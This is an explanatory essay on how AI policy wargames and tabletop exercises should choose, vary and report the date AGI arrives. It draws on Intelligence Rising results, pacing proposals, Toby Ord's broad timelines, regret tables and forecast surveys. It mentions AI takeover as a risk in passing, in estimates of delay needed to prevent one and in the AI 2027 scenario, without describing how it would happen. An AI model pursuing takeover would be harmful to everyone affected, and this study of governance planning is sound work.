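Intelligence Rising fixes its starting point, but later progress depends on how the game is played. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments (the United States and China) and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

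Each turn in *Intelligence Rising* covers two years. According to the game's page at CSER, the Cambridge research centre where its originator worked, a session lasts about four hours and often spans 10 to 14 years, reaching into the 2030s. In each turn the teams negotiate, then commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's. A team gets two policy actions, which can be almost anything its players can describe, and allocates its research effort among projects. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then decides the outcomes for all teams at once. A government in a ten-year game gets only ten policy actions, so using one on a pause means giving up another.

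The technology tree sets out which advances players need before they can attempt others. In these games it has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth level, research can produce what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The two kinds are AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, and a comprehensive set of AI services.

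*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes how research worked in an early version of the game. A team rolled one die for every unit of talent it assigned to a project, so a company with more researchers would probably advance sooner. The arrival date therefore depends on both luck and the players' choices. Players can bring it closer by recruiting researchers or stealing a rival's results, and push it back by moving people to safety work or cutting off a rival's chip supply.

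Two-year turns are too coarse for small delays. A six-month pause is a quarter of a turn, so the facilitator has to either ignore it or round it up to two years. The nine-month game in the example above would end partway through the first turn.

#### A pace the designers thought too fast

The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. They also chose a short timeline because it kept the geopolitics fairly familiar. Avin and colleagues doubted that they could run a realistic role-play in the politics of 2050 or 2100. In 2020 they listed the sped-up timeline among the game's limitations, and they made a point of telling players about it after every game.

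They later found, to their chagrin, that the sped-up pace was the more accurate one. This is their impression, which they did not formally score. It is also weak evidence for choosing dates this way. A date that keeps the politics familiar will always be early, and it did well here because AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected. If progress had stalled in 2021, the same choice would have looked far too early.

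The designers were less accurate about who would make the progress. The game gives the leading roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appear only as outside shocks. By 2024, however, start-ups were leading much of the most innovative work, so a policy that slows two giants will look more effective in the game than it would in an industry where several smaller companies can take their place.

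#### What players did to the timing

The facilitators' reports about timing come largely from memory, as they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. All three helped design the game, are among the paper's four authors, and regularly compared notes while running the game. The players mostly selected themselves, since groups heard about the game by word of mouth and arranged their own sessions. Many were already interested in AI risk, and at least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge of the field.

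When players disrupted the supply of chips, they slowed AI progress without stopping it. In about a third of the more recent games, chips were the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, which ended with the Chinese military seizing the island's chip factories. This set Western companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if it could get the factories running again. The disruptions also caused mistrust and retaliation, which a count of the months of delay would miss. The delay in the games may have been too short, because it was based on the assumption that a new factory in Arizona would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. By the time the facilitators wrote their paper, the expected date had slipped to 2028.

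No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. This is the most solid of the findings on timing, because people easily misremember how often something happened, but three facilitators would probably remember a team that had refused to deploy. The way players came to the game also makes the result more striking, since people who worry about AI risk should be more willing than most to wait. Still, if 40 unconnected teams had faced the choice and none had delayed, the true rate of delay could be as high as about 7%.

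The rules may explain part of it. Several teams often reach the technology on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately for the safety of its own system, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's system has a 70% chance of being safe now. If the leader waits another turn, that chance rises to 80%, but a rival will also have a system with an 80% chance of being safe. The chance that both are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so waiting makes a good ending less likely. A team could therefore care a lot about safety and still deploy. Some players may also just want to see how the game ends, since the session is nearly over.

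Pausing earlier, before anyone reached AGI or its equivalent, often led to better endings, because it left time to check that the systems were safe. This finding is weaker because the facilitators judge how safe an advanced system is, so their own views on pausing affect the result. The teams that paused may also have been better at cooperating, which the facilitators think improves endings anyway. They add that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

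Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and somebody usually broke it. The facilitator privately asked each party whether it was complying, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Designers could copy this rule in any exercise with a movable date. The facilitator would add a few months each turn as long as everyone complied, instead of adding 15 months as soon as the teams sign.

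American elections could also undo a delay. The game holds one every two turns, with dice deciding part of the result. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements. That finding depends heavily on how the players, most of them in Europe and North America, imagine such a president. The facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing one party's president to the other's. But an agreement that has to last several years must survive at least one election.

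Nationalisation tended to come too late to help much in the United States. The American government typically tried to take over a company only towards the end of the game, so it was starting a slow measure when *L* in the inequality was close to zero. It might also face simulated opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. By contrast, the Chinese government and its company often behaved as a single team from the start. The facilitators recommend that real governments assess nationalisation early so that they don't have to improvise it.

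### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 a real company, Anthropic, postponed the training of its next model rather than the deployment of a finished one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

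A day later, Lifland published a much smaller number. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing how the delay hurts a company whose competitors are close behind, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will exist. The postponement happens only once, and Anthropic didn't stop its research. During those six weeks, its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have. A training run that starts in January can use what they learn in December, which probably recovers much of the lost time.

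Pretraining is only one source of progress, so a policy aimed at it alone has limited effect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a pretrained model predicts text. Companies would agree not to lower perplexity past a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself named advances outside pretraining as one of the difficulties.

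The true delay could also be zero. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Audited reports on the company's computing power, like those Lifland proposes, would help settle this.

The right figure for a designer to use depends on which event the exercise sets a date for. If players have to secure the next model's weights before the model exists, they gain the full six weeks, enough time to finish a security upgrade that would have been five weeks late. Players who have to prepare a government for dangerous AI gain about three days.

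Measures that apply repeatedly have a larger effect. Lifland also estimates the effect of making companies wait before using each new model in AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on capability research, and estimates how the cap would affect the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

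| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One company postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
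| Companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on capability research from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

Using the same project's model, Gould and Bostock found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) adds that a cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period are more long-term. Players with only nine months left would therefore probably want the cap first.

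In the earlier example, a one-year delay would turn nine months into 21, leaving the 24-month verification system three months short. A waiting period on top of the cap might make up the difference, but both measures restrict the same research, so their delays may not simply add up. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

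All the delays in the table come from members of one group, and Lifland warns that the figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. A designer who borrows these delays should also try halving and doubling them. If the cap delayed arrival by only six months, players would have 15 months and would probably do better to build something simpler than the verification system. If it delayed arrival by two years, they would have 33 months, and the system would be ready nine months early.

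## Testing whether conclusions hold for earlier and later dates

A designer can halve and double a borrowed delay to check whether a conclusion depends on that uncertain number. The stipulated date is usually much more uncertain than the delay. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why this matters in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He wrote for people choosing careers and grants, but his essay also contains the main argument against building a whole series of exercises around one year.

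### Why Ord wants a wide spread of dates

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans have to produce results before AI reaches it.

Informed people disagree about when AGI will arrive. In early 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI equivalent to a new country full of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone who adopts one side's dates has to think the other side is very unlikely to have the better judgment. Ord doubts that anybody can tell, because the forecasters come from different fields and rely on different evidence.

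Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

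Ord converted Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms, giving a 28% chance of AGI arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A designer who set every exercise in the most likely term would leave out 65% of the probability.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if one side has been forecasting better. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic over the 18 months he examined. Someone who assumed that anything they promised would arrive within six months would actually take 6 to 18 months would have forecast well. This is a reason to give early dates more weight than a simple average of experts would. But 18 months of good short-range forecasts don't show how much work remains before AGI. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord points out that AI keeps mastering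 benchmarks without anyone knowing how many more it must master to reach AGI.

### How different 2035 could be

Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will be much the same as now. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. AI could also change a great deal in the nine years until then, since there were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote.

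Today's leading companies may have failed if they overextended themselves and an investment bubble burst. American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, with voters demanding regulation that no party would propose today. People who warn about AI could have lost influence after so many years without the events they warned about.

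These changes don't all favour the same policies. Mass unemployment would make it easier to win support for a slowdown, while a discredited AI safety movement would make it harder. A designer who adds one 2035 exercise to a series set in 2028 therefore tests only one of many possible versions of 2035. Two contrasting 2035 exercises would be better, perhaps one in which China makes its own advanced chips and one in which it still can't.

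A later date can also reverse a judgement. Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to the American AI companies if AGI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important project of all if AGI is ten years away.

### Work that a near date rules out

Players who have 18 months until AGI will sensibly reject anything that takes five years. Ord's list of such work includes founding research fields and organisations, building movements, writing books, completing doctorates and rising through a government. Some of this work keeps growing for many years. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

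Let *F*(*n*) be the probability that AGI arrives within *n* years. If a project needs *n* years and is worthless when late, it keeps 1 − *F*(*n*) of the value it would otherwise have. It is then still a better choice than a quick project if it would be worth more than

1 / (1 − *F*(*n*))

times as much when finished in time. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of coming sooner, so a book has to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the quick alternative. For somebody who puts the chance at 50%, the book has to be worth twice as much, and at 80%, five times. Even a person who is far more worried than Ord about early arrival could therefore choose a slow project with ten times the payoff.

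An exercise with a fixed date sets *F*(*n*) to either 0 or 1, so a slow project loses either none or all of its value. Ord doesn't claim that slow work is always best, since work done now is also worth more while few people are doing it. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider AI timelines.

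### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

Karnofsky's reply that people will be least prepared if AGI arrives early is still a good argument. Ord accepts it and wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against early arrival.

Preparation for an early date also tends to stay useful if AGI arrives later. Most of a crisis plan written for 2028 would still work in 2035, once somebody had updated the telephone numbers. An inspectorate that opens in 2033, however, can't help with a crisis in 2028. This is a good reason to choose a near date when there is money for only one exercise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to every recommendation, though. A government that bypassed its normal procedures, as some players in Two Moonshots wanted, would regret it if AGI took another ten years.

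Ord answers that people who already work on AI risk may now be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though he admits he can't see everything people are working on. In the interview, he says governments make the opposite mistake, which he considers the bigger one.

Whether a near date corrects a bias or reinforces it depends partly on who is playing. Officials who have never considered that AGI could arrive under the current president will learn something from an exercise in which it does. AI safety researchers may have spent years thinking mostly about early arrival, and would probably learn more from an exercise set in 2035.

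Ord compares a minister's position to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it prepares only for evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. Ord doesn't think each person has to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each one.

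### Three policies and three presidential terms

Suppose a government can fund only one of three policies. A crisis playbook takes a few months to write and goes out of date. A system for verifying a treaty takes several years to build. A new agency takes the longest to set up but does the most good once it is running. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. They assume that a policy helps only if it is ready when AGI arrives. The expected values use the probabilities Ord reads from Kokotajlo's forecast, with all arrival dates after the next term grouped together.

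| Policy | Current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | Later (37%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis playbook | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.82 | 7 |
| Treaty verification | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.32 | 5 |
| New agency | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4.38 | 6 |

Each date picks a different winner, so three well-run exercises set in the three periods would give three different recommendations. Weighted by the probabilities, treaty verification's scores come to

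0.28 × 1 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.37 × 7 = 5.32.

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available at the same date. If AGI arrives in the current term, a government that chose treaty verification scores 1 when the playbook would have scored 6, so its regret is 5. Its regret is 0 if AGI arrives in the next term and 2 if it arrives later. The last column gives each policy's largest regret across the three dates, and a cautious government might choose the policy with the smallest value in that column.

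Treaty verification ranks first under both methods, but it would look like a failure in an exercise set in the current term, where it would score 1 and the playbook 6.

The government may be able to do both, as with the town's evacuation plan and earthworks. If it can also write the playbook, and the two don't need the same people, it could use whichever works better at the time. The scores would then be 6, 7 and 7, with an expected value of 6.72 and a largest regret of 2.

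### What newer forecasts do to the table

The March probabilities were out of date by April, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for the same expert-level AI earlier by about a year and a half.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast an earlier milestone, the point at which AI is so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their ranges were still wide, with Lifland giving a 10% chance that the milestone would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't come before October 2070. All three forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. By November, the project put the chance of full white-collar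 automation before 2028 at 35% to 65%, barring a substantial slowdown.

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from its expert panel. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person. Panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, which could be well after the AI was built. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, which in October predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. The two forecasts came out about four months apart and differ by 23 years.

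The table below applies the same invented scores to three forecasts. Ord gives his median and the chances of arrival within three and five years, and the split by term is a rough interpolation from those. The last row is a rough reading of the November forecasts that accounts for the presidential term running until January 2029.

| Forecast | Current term / next / later | Playbook | Treaty verification | New agency |
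|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% / 20% / 70% | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 28% / 35% / 37% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 60% / 20% / 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Each forecast also produces a different winner. The three forecasts aren't quite comparable, since Ord's concerns AI that is already doubling the speed of science, while the November ones concern AI that could do office work. But a government that had accepted the treaty recommendation in March would have had reason to reconsider by November, even though no one had replayed the exercise or changed a score.

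The largest regrets stay the same in every row, because regret calculated this way ignores probabilities. A government that minimises its largest regret will choose treaty verification even if it is 95% sure that AGI will arrive this term. Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, rather than to have the most impact, as a common mistake in thinking about timelines. He is partly referring to the feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI made obsolete, but his criticism also applies to the calculation. The calculation is probably most useful to a group whose members have to act together but can't agree on the probabilities.

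Work on treaty verification could also change the probabilities by letting governments slow development and delay AGI from this term to the next. In the last row, each percentage point of probability moved to the next term adds 0.06 to the expected value of treaty verification, which would overtake the playbook's if 24 points moved.

### Replaying an exercise with a different lead time

A designer who wants evidence for scores like these can replay an exercise with only the arrival date changed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AGI. RAND repeated Robot Insurgency with different players, and the runs that Girven counted differ in their crises as well. RAND's near-future setting moves forward each year, but the players and the real world change too. The forum post *Wargaming AGI Development* has already proposed using military-style wargames to explore different timelines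 and kinds of takeoff.

A longer lead time means more story to play, which could turn a two-hour session into a two-day one. The designer can avoid this by giving every group the same half hour to prepare and a list of measures with the time each takes to set up. Each group can choose only measures that fit within its lead time of one, five or ten years, and all groups then face the same crisis. The set-up times still reflect the designer's opinion, so the designer may want to ask someone who has built a government agency to check them.

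The replay should first keep the rest of the world unchanged, even though it is odd to have today's companies and president ten years from now. Any difference in results then comes from the longer preparation time or from chance. Next, the designer can keep the ten-year lead time but change the world to one like Ord's 2035. A recommendation that holds with the longer lead time but fails in the changed world depends on today's politics or industry.

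Four runs at each of three dates, with 12 players in a two-hour session, would take 288 person-hours. A designer who doesn't have that much time should start with the date most likely to overturn the conclusion. If a one-year exercise led to the conclusion that using existing powers is better than building an agency, replaying it with a ten-year date is a much harder test than replaying it with an 18-month one. The comparison should focus on which policy does best at each date, since groups with more time will probably do better whatever they choose.

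### Asking players what they would do with more time

A much quicker check is for the facilitator to spend about ten minutes at the end of a session asking players what they would have done with one, five and ten more years. RAND's "day before" step already sends players back in time, and this check specifies how far.

Players should write their answers alone before anyone speaks, because others may defer to a former minister who answers first. For each period, they should list what they would start immediately and which of today's recommendations they would drop. After Robot Insurgency, for instance, a player with one year might settle who can order a data centre disconnected. With five years, the same player might also strengthen the power grid, and with ten, train a new generation of inspectors. If nearly everyone would settle the legal authority first for all three periods, that recommendation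 probably doesn't depend much on the date. The recommendations players would drop may be more revealing, since people tend to add to a list more readily than they remove from it.

The answers have two weaknesses. Players who have just spent two hours on one crisis will probably use the ten years to prepare for it. They may also forget that everyone else gets the same ten years. The facilitator can ask them to write down what China, the AI companies and the attacker would do with that time, then let them revise their own lists. Despite these weaknesses, the answers show what experienced people think they would do, and governments often have years of warning that they don't use.

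### Listing the assumptions behind a conclusion

A designer can also test a conclusion on paper, using assumption-based planning. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed the method for the US Army, and Dewar described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out the load-bearing ones, meaning those that would force the plan to change if they were false. They then ask which of these could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime.

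For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose signposts, which are observable signs that the assumption is failing. They can also take shaping actions to keep it true and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails.

An exercise set in 2028 might conclude that the American government should agree on a slowdown with its own leading companies before approaching China. That conclusion would rest on assumptions that could easily be false in 2035 as Ord describes it.

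| Assumption | Signpost | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A few American companies lead by at least six months | A Chinese or freely downloadable model matches theirs | Approach China at the same time |
| China can't make enough advanced chips | A Chinese company trains a leading model mostly on Chinese chips | Stop counting export controls as bargaining power |
| The leading companies have enough money | One of them can't raise more | Find out who would get its models and chips |
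| Voters care little about AI | Job losses become an election issue | Expect pressure for a faster and cruder law |

Stricter enforcement against chip smuggling would be a shaping action for the second assumption. Opening a private channel to Beijing now would be a hedging action, because the government would already have one if China caught up.

A list of assumptions for the Optimal China game would include its start only nine months before superintelligence. The assumptions that the list's makers all share are the easiest to leave out. Having somebody who wasn't at the exercise write the first draft is one way to find them.

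### Comparing policies across many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a method for doing this on a much larger scale in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts using robust decision making start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, identify the conditions in which it does badly, revise it to deal with them and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in the most likely one.

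If we try every way of dividing 100% probability among the payoff table's three periods and count each equally, treaty verification has the highest expected value in 48% of cases, the playbook in 31% and the agency in 21%. These percentages aren't the probabilities that each policy is right, because nobody thinks every division is equally plausible.

It is more useful to report the conditions in which a policy loses. If we start from the March forecast and change the probability for one period while keeping the other two in proportion, treaty verification stays ahead unless the chance of arrival this term rises above about 45% or the chance of arrival after the next term rises above about 57%. People who disagree on other questions can then debate whether either probability exceeds its threshold.

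The scores should be tested in the same way. If the agency's late score were 12 instead of 9, its expected value under the March forecast would be 5.49, and it would narrowly beat treaty verification. The treaty's score for the next term could fall from 7 to about 4.3 before the agency overtook it. So the recommendation is more sensitive to a modest error about how good a mature agency would be than to one about how well verification would work next term.

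Testing a real policy requires a model that predicts how each policy would turn out for each arrival date, and AI governance has no reliable one. A computer can test a thousand sets of guesses about how a treaty would work, but that doesn't make the guesses more accurate. Exercises could provide evidence for a few of the scores, and analysts could vary the rest.

Someone also has to decide which futures to include. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, began with 25 factors that might affect AI development and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI could speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold, and another was whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of China's. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it thought inconsistent,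 implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories.

The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take every scenario seriously. That works for exploring possible futures, but anyone calculating expected values has to get probabilities from another source. The team also left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because it judged misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. As a result, restricting downloadable models would look like a better policy across the remaining scenarios than it should. Anyone who counts how often a policy succeeds across a set of scenarios therefore needs to know why others were left out.

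### Forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Surveys can cover several futures without anyone playing them out. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It asked them what would happen to the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

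The survey sets all three scenarios in the same year and varies what AI exists by then, rather than the date when a given kind of AI arrives. An exercise could likewise keep the calendar, the president and the election cycle the same and change only the AI.

| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 54% | 52% |
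| Annual growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8% | 13% | 24% |

The economists expected little to change, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks. They mostly thought businesses would take a long time to adopt it, as they had with electricity and personal computers. Players in RAND's economic games were much more alarmed. Moving the arrival date wouldn't resolve that difference, because the economists forecast 6% unemployment even when told to assume very advanced AI.

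Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differed more because they expected different effects from the same AI progress than because they expected different rates of progress. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' sets of answers didn't form a coherent distribution, so the exact split is uncertain. If the result is right, fixing the date removes less disagreement from an economic exercise than a designer might hope. Two groups could play the same scenario, set in the same year, and differ mainly because one expects companies to adopt AI faster than the other does.

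If an exercise set in 2028 and one set in 2035 lead to different conclusions, the date may not explain the whole difference. The same problem arises with labour forecasts. Economists forecast that 59.2% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 after slow AI progress and 55% after rapid progress. With about 270 million adults, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, so AI may not be responsible for the whole gap.

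The range of likely outcomes was also wider under rapid progress. In the economists' pooled forecasts for labour force participation in 2030, the middle 80% ran from about 57% to 65% overall, but from 53% to 64% in the rapid scenario. Experts are therefore least sure of the consequences when AI is early and very capable, so an exercise that assumes this needs more runs or variants to cover the possible outcomes.

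Respondents also forecast the effects of six policies, both in general and under rapid AI progress. Economists expected retraining for displaced workers to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points in general and by 1 point under rapid progress. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by about 2 points in both cases. In the general forecasts, a large federal programme to speed up AI research would raise economic growth the most. Under rapid progress, it tied with retraining at 0.2 points each, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The expected effects of some policies therefore depend on the pace of AI progress, and the ranking of the top two for growth can change.

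The researchers asked people which policies they would support only once, without specifying a pace, rather than for each scenario. Among economists, 72% supported retraining and 37% supported a basic income. Several economists wrote that rapid automation might overwhelm labour-market programmes, so their support for retraining could fall just when its forecast benefit rises. At the end of an exercise, a designer can describe each scenario in turn and have players choose a policy for it.

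The institute uses a similar method with its regular expert panel. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. An exercise that counts only AI's dangers would miss this difference, so it would make any policy that delays AGI look better than it should.

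Three scenarios can leave out many possible futures. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that the panel's question about progress forced people to choose among three futures, even the slowest of which had very advanced AI, so anyone who expected less still had to choose the slow scenario. The objection is now somewhat weaker for software, because the best models already had a time horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026. But an exercise about whether to spend money on preparing for AGI should still include a future in which progress stalls.

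METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot that tied forecasts to observable evidence. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely a rapid acceleration of AI progress and various effects on society would be if AI systems got particular results in hypothetical evaluations. The group was small, but the approach suits assumption-based planning well because a test result can serve as a signpost. A cabinet that can't directly observe whether it is in the rapid scenario can still read that a model has passed a test and look up its plan for that result.

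## Reporting results and revising the date as time passes

Most people who hear about an exercise learn of it from a summary, or from somebody's account of the summary, and the date is the easiest part to repeat. Organisers might report that if AGI arrives in 2028, nobody in government will have clear authority to shut it down. After two or three retellings the "if" is gone, and the organisers seem to have predicted AGI in 2028.

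The best-documented example is the reception of *AI 2027*. The example is imperfect because *AI 2027* was an actual forecast, but it was made with much less confidence in the year than many readers assumed. A stipulated date usually has even less evidence behind it.

### What readers made of the title

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, so the title was already a little out of date. In the scenario, AI progresses during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, but Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere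 from ten weeks to five years.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timelines and government involvement, but then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving the particular goals of the AIs in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Choosing the most likely outcome at each step also tends to make a scenario too fast. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who picks the likelier option every time gets a scenario lasting 30 months. But the chance that all five steps take 6 months is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the most likely total is 54 months, with two steps taking 18 months. The AI Futures Project regarded 2027 as its most likely year overall, so it doesn't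 think it made this mistake. A designer who builds a scenario this way should still expect the date to be too early.

Some readers treated the forecast as a supposition. Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025), a report from Arizona State University, used the scenario to examine whether existing frameworks for responsible innovation could cope if AI moved that fast, and its argument does not depend on the forecast year being correct.

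In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The project complained about similar articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, and presented a prediction based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's.

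The journalists were right that both men's medians had moved later, but they measured the change from the wrong starting point. Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring from 2027 overstated the shift by about a year. The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians prominently and its website showed Lifland's version by default. The Independent even quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, so a correction in the text doesn't necessarily undo the impression left by a title.

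### Whether the year has discredited the work

In 2025, one sympathetic reader expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, because it left out the wars, scandals and sudden regulations that slow things down in practice. Another worried that if 2027 passed quietly, people would use the failed prediction to dismiss other warnings about AI. Defenders of the title replied that no alternative would have attracted as much attention.

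The January coverage, almost two years before the end of 2027, was an early version of what they feared. The forecasters' estimates had previously shifted by much more without making headlines.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
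| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

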